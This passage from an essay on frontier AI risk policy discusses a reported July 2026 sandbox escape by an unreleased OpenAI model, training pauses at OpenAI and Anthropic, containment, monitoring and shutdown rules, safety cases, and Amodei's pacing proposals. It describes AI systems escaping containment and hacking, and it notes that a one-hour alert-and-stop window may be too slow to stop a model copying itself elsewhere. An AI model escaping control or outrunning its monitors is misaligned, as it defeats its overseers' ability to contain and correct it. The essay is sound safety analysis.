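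In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to contain it, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company was slowing its training in response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra had reached this level.

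OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer so that researchers could first gather evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own.

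The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in the case for iterative deployment. The model escaped before its release, so releasing it carefully in stages could not have prevented the escape. If a system becomes dangerous during training, the critical try begins in the laboratory, and developers need safeguards in place before they know what the system can do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the safeguards to this earlier stage. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, but it relies more on alignment later, when models get wider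 access. The evidence for alignment therefore comes largely from contained models, even though an alignment failure would matter most once a model is no longer contained. Difference applies to each of these transitions.

Monitoring and shutdown address Finality only if they are fast enough. Under the rules that Help Net Security describes, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, its staff should then stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent that takes one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. A one-hour response may be fast enough to stop an intruder who is still exploring a network, but not one who needs only a few minutes to copy a model to another computer.

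OpenAI also wants a structured safety argument, which other industries call a *safety case*, before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a long-term aim and says it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In effect, the company accepts Difference and part of Shortfall.

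The table shows which premise each measure mainly addresses.

| Measure | Premise | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker models first | Shortfall | Whether the lessons apply to a model that could do irreparable harm |
| Small training runs before large ones | Difference | Whether some behaviour appears only at full scale |
| Sandboxes and no live internet | Power | Whether they can hold a more capable model |
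| Monitoring and shutdown | Finality | Whether people notice and act in time |
| Safety cases | Shortfall | Whether the argument covers behaviour nobody has seen |
| Pauses | Shortfall | Whether researchers use the time well enough |

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

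The speed limits are most directly relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. If each system differs only slightly from the last, evidence from one is a better guide to the next. The limits could shrink the step to the first system that can do irreparable harm and give people longer to prepare for it, but they would not remove that step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and believes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

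This amounts to denying that Shortfall has to remain true. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, calls this view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without much argument. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But good operations help most when people already know what can go wrong, and people didn't know what could go wrong with Mars Observer's valves.

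A pause would be most useful at the level of capability where AI systems can cause failures serious enough to learn from, but not yet irreparable ones. Developers would then have time to study those failures before going further. To stop there, they have to recognise the level before they pass it, and their competitors have to stop too. Yudkowsky estimates that a company that stops alone has about two years before several others reach the same point.

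Amodei thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In a single-chance deployment, however, the most convincing evidence for that belief might be the failure itself. A promise to stop is therefore most useful if the company says beforehand which results from survivable tests would make it stop. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.
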